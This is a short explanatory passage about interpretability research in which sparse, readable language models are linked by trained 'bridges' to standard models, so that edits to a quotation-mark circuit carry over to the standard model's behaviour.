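Studying readable models is only useful here if the findings also apply to standard models, which may solve the same task differently. The bracket-counting mistake is one finding that did transfer. Gao and colleagues also tried linking the two kinds of model directly by training a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate its internal values into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A second test, on whether a line of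 code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both models had only four layers, but researchers could use the same method to test whether a circuit found in a readable model also exists in a larger standard one.
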